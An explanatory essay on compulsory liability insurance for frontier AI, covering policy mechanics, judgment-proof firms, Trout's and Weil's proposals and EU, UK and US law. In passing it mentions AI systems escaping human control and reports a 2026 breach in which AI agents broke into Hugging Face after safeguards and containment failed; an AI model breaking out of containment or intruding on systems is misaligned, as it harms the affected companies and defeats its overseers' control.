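# Mandatory liability insurance for advanced AI and the limits of one-year policies

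## What liability insurance is and why some want to make it compulsory for AI

Liability insurance pays what the policyholder owes to others for harm it caused. A driver's liability policy pays for the broken leg of a cyclist the driver hits, but not for damage to the driver's own car. Most US states require car owners to carry liability insurance, and operators of nuclear plants must carry it too. Several scholars now propose a similar requirement for advanced AI. It would apply to frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest current capability, or to deployers, the companies and people who use AI systems, whether or not they built them. Insurers would stand to lose money if the AI caused harm, so they would have reason to price the risk and demand safeguards.

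Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, recommended compulsory insurance for frontier AI developers against catastrophic accidents, using nuclear power as the model. Much of the case for compulsory insurance comes from Trout, who now works at an AI insurance start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, and so has a stake in that market.

Harms from AI vary enormously in size. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes an escalation from chatbots that invented refund policies in 2022 to wrongful-death suits in 2025. It also considers possible future harms such as biological attacks, the collapse of critical infrastructure and AI systems that escape human control.

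### From purchase to claim

A firm applies for a policy by describing its business to an insurer. The insurer's underwriters, who decide which risks to take and on what terms, look at the firm's size, sector and precautions. For an AI agent, a system that plans and acts with little human oversight, Trout and colleagues propose that underwriters ask whether the agent only recommends actions or also carries them out, and whether it deals with customers directly.

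The insurer then quotes a premium, usually for one year of cover. The premium has to cover the claims the insurer expects on average, its expenses, and a capital charge, which pays for the money it must hold against a loss far above the average. Solvency rules in Europe and the United States typically base that amount on a loss expected once in 200 years.

The policy limit is the most the insurer will pay. Suppose a company that sells an AI bookkeeping agent buys a policy for the calendar year 2027 with a limit of $10m, and agrees to bear the first $1m of any loss itself. That $1m is its deductible or, strictly, a self-insured retention, because it sits outside the limit. In May the agent misstates a client's accounts, and the client wins $14m in court. The company pays the first $1m, the insurer pays the next $10m, and the company pays the last $3m. That claim exhausts the year's limit,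 so the insurer would pay nothing on a second claim in September.

Many policies also cap each claim separately. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, gives the example of a technology company with a $5m limit per claim. If a single data breach leads to 50 lawsuits, the insurer pays $5m in total.

When someone sues, the insurer typically pays for the legal defence as well as the damages, though it may refuse if the policyholder broke the terms of the contract. It will also refuse if the loss falls under an exclusion, a clause that removes a named kind of loss from coverage. Policies almost always exclude war, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, according to Trout, and these account for a good part of what people fear from AI. Since January 2026, US insurers have also been able to add a standard clause that excludes generative AI from general liability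 policies.

Older policies often neither mention AI nor exclude it. Insurers call this silent cover, and it leads to disputes. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* that the same loss might count as a cyber incident, a professional error, a crime or a media claim, each under a different policy. The firm may not learn which policy, if any, covers the loss until it files a claim.

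The policy lapses at the end of its term unless both sides renew it. The insurer can raise the price, add an exclusion, ask for a new precaution or decline to renew, and the policyholder can switch to a competitor. Insurers also buy their own insurance, called reinsurance. A reinsurer takes over part of a single large risk or a share of a whole class of policies, which lets the insurer write larger policies than its own capital would support.

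### When the harm and the lawsuit are years apart

Two kinds of liability policy treat delayed claims differently. An occurrence policy covers harm that happens during its term, even if the claim comes later. A claims-made policy covers claims made during its term, often only for conduct after a stated "retroactive date". David Halbreich, an insurance recovery lawyer, explains in Help Net Security's *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* that policies for professional errors and directors' decisions, both essential for AI companies, are typically claims-made.

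Suppose a developer releases a faulty medical triage model on 1 March 2027. The model's advice injures a patient on 10 June 2027, and the patient sues on 5 February 2030.

- If the developer held an occurrence policy for 2027, the insurer of 2027 pays, more than two years after the policy ended.
- If the developer buys claims-made cover, the 2027 policy is irrelevant and the 2030 policy responds, provided that its retroactive date is no later than 1 March 2027. With a retroactive date of 1 January 2028, or with no policy in force in 2030, the developer pays alone.

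Insurers often set the retroactive date at the day the firm first bought cover from them, so changing insurers can leave a gap in cover, although Halbreich says insurers will often agree to an earlier date. If a customer discovers that a model's output has been getting worse for eighteen months, the current policy can still cover the claim even if the early errors predate the policy. But if another customer complained of the same errors in an earlier year, a "related claims" clause can link the new claim to the old one and exclude it from the current policy.

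The patient's suit is a long-tail claim, meaning one that arrives years after the conduct behind it. The phrase says nothing about size. A tail risk, by contrast, is a very unlikely but very large loss, and it may be plain to everyone within hours, as when an attacker uses an AI system to shut down a power grid. A lending model that slowly goes wrong could produce long-tail claims of quite modest size, and some disasters would be both enormous and slow to reach the courts. (To add to the confusion, the trade also uses "tail coverage" for an extra period in which a firm may report claims after its policy has ended.)

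### A firm that cannot pay for the harm it does

The economic argument for compulsory insurance begins with the problem of judgment-proof firms, which cannot pay the damages a court could award and so are not fully deterred by them. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone with assets of $30,000, who will treat a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000 because either would take everything. Such a person takes too little care and engages in dangerous activities too readily.

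The same arithmetic works at the scale of an AI disaster, shown here with illustrative figures rather than estimates. The disaster would do $500bn of harm and has a 0.1% chance of happening in any given year. The firm responsible could pay at most $50bn. A safeguard costing $200m a year would halve the chance of the disaster.

| | Society | The firm |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the disaster happens | $500bn | $50bn |
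| Expected yearly loss without the safeguard | $500m | $50m |
| Expected yearly loss with the safeguard | $250m | $25m |
| Yearly saving from the safeguard | $250m | $25m |
| Yearly cost of the safeguard | $200m | $200m |
| Net yearly gain | $50m | −$175m |

In expectation, the safeguard saves society $250m a year but saves the firm only $25m, so the firm declines it even though it is worth having. The firm would need to be able to pay $400bn in damages before the safeguard saved it as much as it cost.

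The table assumes strict liability, under which a firm is liable for harm without proof that it was careless. Under a negligence rule, a firm that took proper care owes nothing, and Shavell shows that this makes the problem milder. If a court would count the safeguard as proper care, installing it would spare the firm its whole expected liability of $50m instead of half. That is still far less than the safeguard's price of $200m, although a firm that could pay $200bn would now find the safeguard worth buying.

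The firm would not choose to insure against the full harm either, which is why some want the law to require it. A premium equal to the expected loss would be $500m a year, and nine-tenths of it would cover damage that the firm would never have had to pay for if uninsured. In Shavell's model, a firm that cares only about its average profit never buys such cover, and a cautious firm buys it only if its assets are large enough.

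Now suppose the law requires the firm to insure for the full $500bn, and the insurer bases the premium on the risk. The premium is $500m without the safeguard and $250m with it, so the firm spends $200m on the safeguard to save $250m in premiums. The requirement also makes the firm pay the whole expected cost of its activity, so a firm will not run a dangerous model that earns less than the premium.

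All this depends on whether the insurer can see the safeguard. If it can't, the premium is the same whether or not the firm installs one, so the firm has no financial reason to do so. That is worse than having no insurance, because an uninsured firm would have paid up to $25m a year to halve the threat to its own $50bn. Shavell concludes that compulsory full cover leads firms to take the right level of care if insurers can observe it, and no care if they can't.

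Insurance that covers only part of the harm can still strengthen the incentive to take care. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, considers a person with $100,000 who might cause $1m of harm. Uninsured, this person gains $100 by cutting the chance of harm by a tenth of a percentage point. With $500,000 of cover and an insurer that can observe the effort, the same reduction lowers the premium by $500. The article's alternative is to allow only people or firms with enough assets of their own to take part in the activity. This leaves their incentives unchanged, but it shuts out some whose activity does more good than harm. Both of Shavell's models assume premiums equal to the expected loss, with nothing added for expenses or capital. Actual premiums are higher, and the difference could be considerable for a very rare and very large loss.

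Whether AI companies are judgment-proof depends on the size of the harm. In the 2025 article, Trout considers a harm of about $20bn, roughly the most that any one company can insure commercially. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each have net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars and could pay that much themselves, so Trout expects insurance to do little about this particular problem for the largest developers. Smaller developers may be unable to pay it, and a harm of $500bn would strain even a very rich company. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) considers catastrophes that would leave few parties, if any, to hold to account. It proposes a compulsory government indemnity, with fees that rise with the risk.

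### Five premises

Advocates give other reasons for a mandate besides limited means. Their full case requires five things to be true.

1. Liability alone deters AI companies too little. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, adds several causes to judgment-proofness. Companies are racing for a market that may leave room for few winners. Each bears the full cost of its safety research while competitors share the benefit. One company's accident could ruin the reputation of the whole industry, as Three Mile Island did for nuclear power, yet each would prefer the others to pay for preventing it. And young organisations tend to neglect rare disasters.

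2. Insurers can price the risk. They need not forecast a disaster exactly, but premiums have to follow the danger closely enough that a safer firm pays less than a reckless one. Past losses are a poor guide to a technology that changes this fast. Trout and colleagues would have insurers lean on tests of the systems themselves, including red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave.

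3. Insurers can carry the risk. They must be able to find the capital to pay a very large claim, and to do so at a premium that firms can afford. A loss is easiest to insure, on the criteria that Leung and colleagues use, when it is accidental, when its chance and size can be assessed, when it does not strike many policyholders at once and when there is a ceiling on it. Where AI harm falls short of this, advocates look to reinsurers, to mutuals (insurers that their policyholders own) and to governments for the rest.

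4. Insurers will make their policyholders safer. Insurance by itself tends to do the opposite, through moral hazard, the weaker incentive to take care once someone else pays for the loss. Against it advocates set the insurer's regulatory effect: the reduction in harm that comes from pricing, inspecting and setting conditions, from refusing bad risks and from leaving part of each loss with the policyholder. The effect is "net" when it exceeds the moral hazard, and a mandate that aims to reduce harm needs a net effect.

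5. Insurers' interest lasts long enough to reward slow safeguards. A policy usually runs for a year, while research on how to keep a new kind of model under control may take several years to prevent its first claim. Trout points to motor insurers, which put money into longer-term safety research, on headlight design for example, and could expect to profit from lower or steadier losses later on.

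## Who would have to insure, against what, and for how much

Proposals for AI insurance tend to run together four legal duties that have quite different effects.

Under mandatory liability insurance, the company that creates the risk must buy the cover, just as drivers must. If a law required frontier developers to buy insurance and no insurer would sell them a policy, they would have to stop their work even though nobody had judged it too dangerous.

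A duty to offer cover applies to insurers, so companies can still go without insurance unless the law also requires them to buy it. Trout's 2025 article describes two cases in which the government had to push insurers to sell. After the attacks of September 2001, affordable terrorism insurance disappeared from the US market, and in the early days of nuclear power no insurer would cover a plant.

A proof-of-funds rule only requires a company to show that it could pay damages. California's vehicle code, for example, requires a manufacturer that tests self-driving cars on public roads to show that it could pay $5m, through an insurance policy, a surety bond or its own assets. A rich company can satisfy such a rule with its own assets, without any outsider reviewing its safety.

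Under a certification scheme, a private verifier inspects the company and vouches for it, but does not pay the victims if its assessment is wrong.

The main proposals for frontier developers all begin with a duty to buy. They disagree about nearly everything else.

### Liability for critical AI occurrences

Trout's 2024 paper ties the duty to buy insurance to a special liability rule that would govern "critical AI occurrences", meaning events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. A statute might identify them by the money lost, the kind of technical failure, the type of threat (such as a biological weapon) or the target (such as a power grid).

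The developer would be strictly liable for these events and would lose most of the usual defences. It could still argue that the claimant wrongfully caused the harm or failed to limit it.

Liability would be exclusive as well. If a hospital deployed a model that caused a disaster, victims could claim only from the developer. One disaster would then draw on one policy instead of dozens, and insurers could commit more money to that policy. Trout picks developers because deployers can do less to prevent harm as models become more autonomous, and developers know far more about the models.

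Finally, the law would cap total liability. Trout argues that premiums would be prohibitive without a cap. The cap need not weaken deterrence much, because a developer can't lose more than its assets anyway, and he would set the cap well above them. He also suspects that a cap far above $200bn would make developers do less without making them more careful.

That suspicion is hard to test, but it matters a lot. In the earlier example, a safeguard costing $200m a year halved a 0.1% yearly chance of a $500bn disaster. If the law capped liability at $200bn and the developer had to insure for all of it, the safeguard would save the developer only $100m a year, so the developer would still decline to adopt it. If a developer's work does more expected harm than good, getting the developer to do less of it is a good outcome.

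The 2024 paper gives three reasons besides judgment-proofness for making insurance mandatory. First, the companies that win the race are likely to be those that most underestimate the danger, and a premium would give them a definite bill now instead of a possible one later. Second, when insurance is voluntary, the riskiest developers have the most reason to buy it, so premiums rise and safer developers drop out. A mandate keeps the safer developers insured. Third, insurers would act partly as regulators, and lawmakers could learn from the rules insurers tried.

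### A broad mandate or a narrow one

By 2025 Trout had come to think that a badly designed mandate would achieve almost nothing. His article compares two designs.

The broad, shallow version of the mandate would require many developers and deployers to insure against a wide range of harms, including small and frequent ones, with policy limits of around $100m. Insurers could write in exclusions. A company could also satisfy the law through a captive, an insurer owned by the company it insures.

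Trout expects that several insurers specialising in unusual risks would probably compete to sell this cover, and that they would mostly wait for claims before working out what to charge. They would exclude catastrophes wherever the law allowed it. Companies such as Google and Microsoft would use their captives, which are insurers they own to cover their own risks. Businesses would at least know more clearly what their policies covered, but he sees little gain in safety.

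The narrow, deep version would require only a few developers at the very frontier to insure, and only against named catastrophes. The coverage limit would be at least $2bn. Insurers could not exclude the failure of critical infrastructure, harm from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or systemic failures among widely used AI agents. Insurers would need a strong financial rating (the article suggests an A or better from AM Best, which rates insurers). Captives that insure only their parent company would not qualify.

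The ban on captives matters because a captive's losses are its parent's losses, so it has no reason to object when the parent wants to cut corners to stay ahead. A captive would also do nothing to encourage research that benefits competitors or to correct a founder's overconfidence. Trout adds that if the largest companies could insure themselves, their smaller rivals would need cover that hardly anyone sells. A compromise may be possible because captives can buy reinsurance, and a captive that passed most of its risk to outside reinsurers would put someone else's money at stake.

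A narrow mandate also requires insurers willing to sell the cover. Trout concludes from conversations with insurers that a few hundred million dollars of it might be available at a steep price, but that the market would probably fail much above $500m. He therefore wants the government to encourage developers to form a mutual insurer. If they don't, it should threaten to create a joint underwriting association, a body through which insurers cover a risk together, and force insurers to take part. The mutual would be cheaper for developers because it would return any surplus to them.

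Either body would almost certainly be a monopoly, and this affects which liability rule works best. Under a negligence rule, courts in practice judge a company largely by its industry's usual standards. An insurer that covered the whole industry could keep claims down by keeping those standards low, and would have little reason to pay for research that might raise them. Under strict liability, the insurer would pay for the harm whatever the standard was. For this reason, Trout prefers to combine strict liability with a single insurer.

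Trout works for an insurance start-up, which did not fund the article. The mandate he favours would cover only a few companies and probably place them all with one insurer, so other designs would bring a start-up more customers.

### What a $2bn limit can do

The size of the limit determines which problem a mandate can solve. In the same example, an uninsured developer that can pay $50bn from its own assets saves $25m a year in expected losses by adopting the safeguard. If the law requires it to carry $2bn of cover, at a premium equal to the expected claim, the premium is $2m a year without the safeguard and $1m with it. The mandate therefore raises the developer's yearly saving from $25m to $26m, for a safeguard that costs $200m.

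Actual premiums would be far higher than the expected claim, so an insurer could offer a bigger discount than that. But the insurers Trout spoke to suggested prices of about 6% to 10% of the limit, and only for much smaller policies. Even at 10%, the premium for a $2bn limit would be $200m, and the insurer would have to waive all of it to cover the cost of the safeguard.

For a company this rich, a $2bn mandate would do very little through price alone. Its value would have to come from the conditions in the policy, the insurer's inspections, and research that developers pay for jointly. Trout relies mainly on these. But for a smaller developer with assets of $500m, the same policy would raise the amount at stake from $500m to $2.5bn.

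This is in some tension with the 2024 paper, which proposed a cap on liability well above what developers could pay, backed by compulsory insurance, but set no policy limit. A $2bn policy is far below the assets of the largest developers.

Mandatory liability insurance also covers only harm that a court would make someone pay for. Trout concedes that insurance struggles with harm that is spread thinly over many people or that nobody can trace to a particular company. If AI systems gradually ruined local newspapers, for instance, it is hard to see who would sue whom, or what claim an insurer would have to pay.

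### Adding public money

*Reinsuring AI* (2025) proposes splitting losses among three layers of insurance. Frontier developers would have to buy private liability insurance, an industry-run pool would cover recurring, non-catastrophic losses, and the federal government would reinsure losses that are very unlikely and very large. The paper cites precedents in nuclear power, terrorism, flood, crop and medical malpractice insurance. It presents insurance as an alternative to licensing systems that require regulators to predict which models will be dangerous.

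The industry pool would cover recurring losses, nearly the opposite of Trout's mutual, which would cover catastrophes. Ordinary insurers are usually most willing to take on recurring losses, so it isn't obvious that developers would need a pool for them once claims had begun to accumulate. The federal layer raises a harder problem, because if the government charged the same for reinsurance regardless of what a developer did, developers and their insurers could pass the worst risks to the government at a flat price. Trout warns that a poorly designed government backstop would create severe moral hazard.

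In their 2026 report, Trout and colleagues reach a similar view of the largest risks. Ordinary insurers can cover agents that make costly mistakes, but they doubt that these insurers can cover biological attacks, infrastructure collapse or loss of control over an AI system. They suggest that these risks will need special institutions, possibly including a developers' mutual, government support and catastrophe bonds, whose investors earn a return but lose their money if a specified disaster happens.

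### Insurers in the verifier's place

Most US lawmakers who want private oversight of AI have turned to independent verification organisations. Under these plans, the state sets the level of safety it wants and licenses the organisations, which compete to certify developers. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield developed the idea under the name "regulatory markets". Its supporters argue that private specialists understand the technology better than any agency and can update their tests faster than a legislature can amend a law.

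Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, objects that the developer would usually choose and pay its own verifier. Credit-rating agencies had the same conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, when issuers of securities could shop around for a favourable rating. A verifier that wants repeat business has reason to be lenient, and competition among verifiers adds to the pressure.

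Fathom (2026), the nonprofit that has promoted the verifier model across the United States, relies on the government to revoke a verifier's licence when its work is inadequate. Weil replies that the reason for using verifiers was that the government lacked the expertise it would need to second-guess them.

His alternative is to require developers to carry liability insurance and give the verifier's job to their insurers. The government would set the minimum cover for different circumstances and check that insurers were solvent, neither of which requires it to judge AI models. Insurers would hire the specialists or contract out the testing. An insurer would have to pay the claims if it judged a developer too leniently, and could lose the customer if it judged too harshly. Carrying the insurance would not give the developer legal immunity.

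The policy would cover all of the developer's operations for a year, including ordinary model updates. The insurer would reassess the risk if the developer undertook a new frontier training run or decided to publish a model's weights (the numbers needed to run it), or if a model had capabilities beyond those the insurer had evaluated.

Developers would choose and pay their insurers too, so Weil's plan depends on leniency costing insurers money. It would for losses that happen fairly often, but an insurer that ignored a 0.1% yearly risk would have a 99% chance of getting through ten years without paying for it, and could meanwhile undercut a more careful rival. Trout also expects competing insurers to underprice new kinds of cover to gain customers and data.

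Weil accepts the point for extreme catastrophes. He writes that an insurer then has no more at stake than a paid auditor, because the disaster is very unlikely and the insurer could not pay for it. He would require insurers to disclose their risk assessments, make them liable for false ones, and keep public oversight of the risks that premiums do not reflect. But that oversight requires someone in government to understand those risks, and he objected to licensing verifiers because it has the same requirement.

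His better argument is that the same precautions often prevent both small and large disasters. Tighter security, stronger containment during tests and closer monitoring of agents would reduce the claims insurers expect to pay and also make a catastrophe less likely. He cites the breach of July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Weakened safeguards and failed containment caused that breach, and they could also contribute to something far worse. The argument is persuasive for security and containment, but less so for research into controlling future models, which may not prevent any claim that today's insurer would pay.

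Weil and Trout also disagree about what should happen when a developer can't get affordable cover. Weil thinks a developer forced to slow down by its premium shows the system is working. Trout thinks stopping AI development because nobody sells the insurance would not be a real success. Both can be right, depending on why the developer can't get cover. A developer learns something useful from a high price that reflects a high risk. If insurers refuse everyone because the risk is unfamiliar, a careful developer has to stop along with a reckless one.

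Verifiers and insurers could work together, since an insurer might accept a good verifier's findings. Trout acknowledges that both carry the risk that governments will rely on private supervision and never build the expertise to regulate AI themselves. He points out that private supervision can also lead to public rules, as when US insurers lobbied for compulsory airbags.

The table compares the proposals for which the terms are clearest.

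| | Trout, 2024 | Trout, 2025: the broad mandate he rejects | Trout, 2025: the narrow mandate he prefers | Weil, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Frontier developers | Many developers and deployers | A few developers at the frontier | AI developers |
| Harms | Critical AI occurrences | Many kinds, often small | Named catastrophes | Harm that private capital can pay for |
| Policy limit | No figure | About $100m | $2bn or more | A minimum that the government sets |
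| Exclusions | No rule | Insurers may add many | None for infrastructure failure, weapons of mass destruction or systemic agent failures | No rule |
| Who may insure | Probably a joint pool or a mutual | Anyone, including captives | Highly rated insurers, no pure captives | Insurers that meet solvency and conduct rules |
| Liability rule | Strict, exclusive and capped | Strict liability would help | Strict liability would help | Ordinary liability, with no immunity |

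### Rules for deployers

Europe came closest to a general insurance requirement for those who deploy AI. In October 2020 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to propose a regulation that would make operators of high-risk AI systems strictly liable and require them to carry liability insurance. "Operator" included the business that ran the system and benefited from it, and any company that continuously supplied the system's data and technical support. A developer that hosted its own model could therefore also have been required to insure.

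The Parliament's draft capped compensation at €2m for death or injury, and at €1m for damage to property and certain financial losses. Each cap applied to the combined claims of all victims of one operation of the system. If ten people had each suffered €1m of injuries, each would have received €200,000. Ordinary insurers could have covered these sums, but the victims of a large accident would have gone mostly uncompensated. Injured people would have had 30 years to sue, which is a long time for an insurer to remain exposed to claims.

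The Commission did not take up the insurance duty. Its AI Liability Directive, proposed in September 2022, would have made it easier for victims to prove fault and left compulsory insurance to a later review. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. The EU's new Product Liability Directive will apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for defective software, including AI, even if they were not at fault, but does not require them to insure. The EU's AI Act normally requires the bodies that certify certain high-risk systems to insure their certification work.

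Britain has gone further for self-driving vehicles. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, when an insured vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer must compensate the people injured, who don't have to show whether the owner, the manufacturer or a software supplier was at fault. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was responsible, which gives it a reason to investigate the technology. Policies may exclude an insured person's own injuries if that person made forbidden changes to the software or failed to install an update they should have known was critical to safety. The insurer must still pay other victims, but can try to recover the money from the insured person.

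This works because motor insurance already existed, and because car crashes are frequent, mostly small and mostly unconnected. AI deployments in general are more closely connected. More than 80% of them depend on just three providers of underlying models, according to Trout and colleagues. A mandate on deployers would produce thousands of separate policies, but a flaw in one provider's model could lead to claims on many of them at once. For small and local harm, the deployer is still a sensible party to insure, since it decides what the system is used for, such as drafting letters or approving loans.

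### The legal position in October 2026

No law in force appears to require frontier developers to carry liability insurance for harm their models cause. The pending US bill that comes closest to requiring it relies on verifiers, and California has already chosen them.

SB 813, California's bill on private verifiers, is now law as Chapter 179 of the Statutes of 2026. Weil wrote on 29 July 2026 that it had failed that session, but LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026), which reproduces the legislature's record, shows that it was then waiting for an Assembly hearing. The bill had stalled in a Senate committee in May 2025 and returned in January 2026. It passed both houses on 30 August, and the governor approved it on 9 September.

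The part of the bill that Weil most objected to did not become law. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025) describes the March 2025 bill as granting civil immunity for harm caused by certified AI. Another version would have had courts presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, unless the victim showed otherwise. The successive official summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that this presumption was removed before the bill passed. The summary of the final law mentions no duty to insure.

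California's system is voluntary, and no developer has to commission an audit, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026). If someone sues over harm from a model, the fact that the company had an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A companion law, AB 1405, bars auditors from taking on work where a financial or other interest would be likely to impair their objectivity. This partly answers Weil's complaint, although auditors still depend on fees from the companies they examine. On 18 September the governor ordered officials to publish the criteria for verifiers by May 2027. He also asked for advice by 16 November 2026 on placing verifiers inside frontier companies.

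Under a pilot scheme, Connecticut may approve up to five verifiers. According to Weil, their certificates would help a company in court but would not protect it completely.

In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers, who would audit how they manage risk and report to federal officials. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The bill does not seem to require insurance, and Weil, who would like it to, says this would take an amendment. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the House referred the bill to committee on 23 July. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hopes for a hearing in November and thinks a combined package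 could be ready for a vote in December. The draft package would override, for three years, state laws on how companies build AI models, which might prevent states from requiring developers to carry insurance, depending on the final wording.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, has drafted a model bill that takes up the liability half of Trout's 2024 plan without the insurance. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, which it defines as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1bn of property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The harm could come from one event or build up over twelve months. Deployers would be exempt, and developers could not use contracts to shift their liability onto them.

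The institute's summary includes neither a cap on liability nor a duty to insure. If several developers contributed to the model, each would be liable to the victims for the full damages, so victims could seek the whole sum from the richest. But a small developer that acted alone could lose no more than its assets, however strict the law.

The bill would also allow claims many years after a model's release. A developer that published a model's weights would remain strictly liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophic harm, even when the harm came from someone else's modified version. Victims would then have six years from discovering an injury to sue. If a developer published weights in January 2027 and they contributed to a disaster in December 2031, victims could sue as late as December 2037.

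## Whether insurers make the firms they cover safer

The price of a $2bn policy would barely influence the largest developers, so the case for a mandate rests mainly on what insurers do besides charging premiums. The safety benefit of those activities has to outweigh the moral hazard the policy creates, which grows with the policy limit.

Suppose a factory has ten accidents a year without insurance. After it is insured, its managers become careless and accidents rise to fifteen. The insurer then sends inspectors, and accidents fall to twelve. The insurer can truthfully say that its inspectors prevent three accidents a year, but the factory is still more dangerous than it was without insurance. A net regulatory effect would require fewer than ten accidents a year.

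### Two views of insurers as regulators

Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012), in *Outsourcing Regulation*, argue that private insurers could regulate safety better than the government in a number of fields. Anyone who regulates a firm needs to know how it behaves, how it should behave and what penalty to set if it falls short. In a condensed version for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, they argue that government regulators have no general advantage in working this out and earn nothing extra for doing it well. An insurer, by contrast, loses money if it misjudges a firm. They write that insurers already regulate some fields more than the government does, and that the law there only needs a simple rule making someone either absolutely liable or not liable at all.

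Trout draws on their work to explain why an insurer would try to make the firms it covers safer. Once it has sold a policy, the insurer saves what it would have paid on every claim it prevents. Lower risk also allows lower premiums, which attract customers. Large companies often buy insurance partly for the safety advice that comes with it, and a firm's willingness to accept scrutiny helps the insurer identify good customers.

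Abraham and Schwarcz (2022), in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance*, accept that insurers try to contain moral hazard, the tendency of policyholders to take less care once they are insured. But they think it misleading to expect much more, particularly that insurance will replace health and safety regulation or add a great deal to it. On this view, an insurer that inspects a factory it covers would mostly be offsetting the drop in care that the insurance itself had caused. Sceptics also point to insurers that underprice risks to win customers, or that help policyholders avoid liability by ticking boxes and hiding information.

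In *The Dark Side of Insurance*, Avraham and Porat (2023) fear that insurers might take steps to increase risk. Their example is ransomware, where criminals lock a company's data and demand payment. When insurers pay the ransoms, the money funds more attacks, which increase demand for insurance. Other scholars dispute this, and a mandate would weaken insurers' motive to increase risk, since firms would have to buy cover however safe they became.

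Ben-Shahar and Logue are closer to Abraham and Schwarcz than all this suggests. Everyone in the debate accepts that insurers sometimes reduce harm, and according to Trout, even Abraham and Schwarcz think specialised insurers can be quite good at it. The two sides disagree about how often and when it happens. Trout thinks it depends on how the firm would have behaved without insurance. If liability already made the factory take proper care, no insurer could bring its accidents below ten. If the factory was judgment-proof, or its managers ignored rare disasters, an insurer would have room to make it safer. He thinks AI developers fit the second description. But insurers can do little to make developers safer unless they can tell careful ones from careless ones.

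### What an insurer must be able to see

Baker and Swedloff's *Regulation by Liability Insurance* lists seven ways liability insurers act like regulators, from setting prices to dealing with public officials. Some of these require the insurer to know much more about the firm than others do.

A deductible requires the insurer to know less about the firm than other ways of encouraging safety do. It gives the firm a reason to prevent losses even if the insurer doesn't know what precautions the firm takes. The insurer only has to observe the loss and be confident that the firm can pay its share. But a firm with a $1m deductible and a $500m policy has no financial reason to care whether an accident costs $10m or $400m. Abraham and Schwarcz argue that a deductible is really just the absence of insurance. Trout replies that even small payments can change behaviour more than their size would suggest,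 and cites the RAND Health Insurance Experiment. That experiment studied how much medical care people used, so it is only indirect evidence about how thoroughly a company would test a model.

To set risk-based premiums, an insurer must be able to tell, before any loss, which firms take a precaution and roughly how much it reduces expected claims. Motor insurers partly manage this by raising premiums after a claim, because drivers crash often enough for insurers to learn something about their driving from their records. But a developer with a 1% yearly chance of causing a disaster will probably have the same clean record after five years as a developer with a 0.1% chance.

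Insurers can learn more by inspecting. Nuclear insurers send engineers into the plants they cover, and some motor insurers track how their customers drive. But an inspector has to be able to recognize danger, and Trout acknowledges that almost all the relevant expertise on frontier AI is inside the AI industry. Narrow tools are easier to assess than general-purpose models because they have a defined job and an insurer can count their mistakes. Munich Re, a large reinsurer, covers the performance of an AI tool for screening mortgages that it has evaluated itself, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS.

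Inspection is also expensive, so insurers concentrate on large customers. Industry insiders told Trout that policies with limits above about $100m get a disproportionate share of attention. This is a reason to mandate insurance for a few developers rather than thousands of deployers. Some insurers also hold back because they can become liable themselves if they take on serious safety work and it goes wrong.

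An insurer needs to know less to require a safety measure than to offer a discount for it. Multi-factor authentication, for instance, makes users confirm a login with a second step, such as a code sent to a phone. An insurer must estimate how many claims this prevents to offer a discount for it, but can require it just by believing that it is worth having and checking that the firm uses it. Trout suggests that AI insurers could likewise require protection against prompt injection, in which someone plants text that a model follows as if it were an instruction. According to CSIS, underwriters at the insurer Beazley already ask structured questions about AI governance as a condition of cover.

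The insurer can also check after a loss and refuse to pay if the firm broke its promise. That threat conflicts with compulsory insurance, because victims would lose their compensation. Lawmakers could make the insurer pay the victims first and recover the money from the firm, much as Britain does when someone tampers with a self-driving vehicle's software. But the threat would then deter only firms with enough money left to repay the insurer.

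An insurer can refuse bad risks as long as it can recognise the worst applicants. Whether refusing them makes anyone safer depends on what a rejected firm does next. Without a mandate, the firm can carry on uninsured, and if several insurers are competing, it may find one that checks applicants less carefully.

To do safety research, an insurer must understand why losses happen across many customers. CSIS gives two examples from the US. In 1896, fire insurers founded the National Fire Protection Association, which still writes model fire codes. Motor insurers funded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which was founded in 1959 and whose crash tests have influenced car design for decades. Investigators can examine a burnt building or a crashed car, but an insurer that can't find out which safeguard failed has little to study. Rivals may also share the benefit of whatever an insurer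 learns.

### What studies of other industries found

Few studies are strong enough to show whether insurance made anyone safer, as Trout admits in his review. One problem is that people who buy insurance differ from those who don't. For example, households that buy more cover against natural disasters also tend to take more precautions, apparently because they worry more. In a simple comparison, the caution these buyers already had would look like an effect of the insurance.

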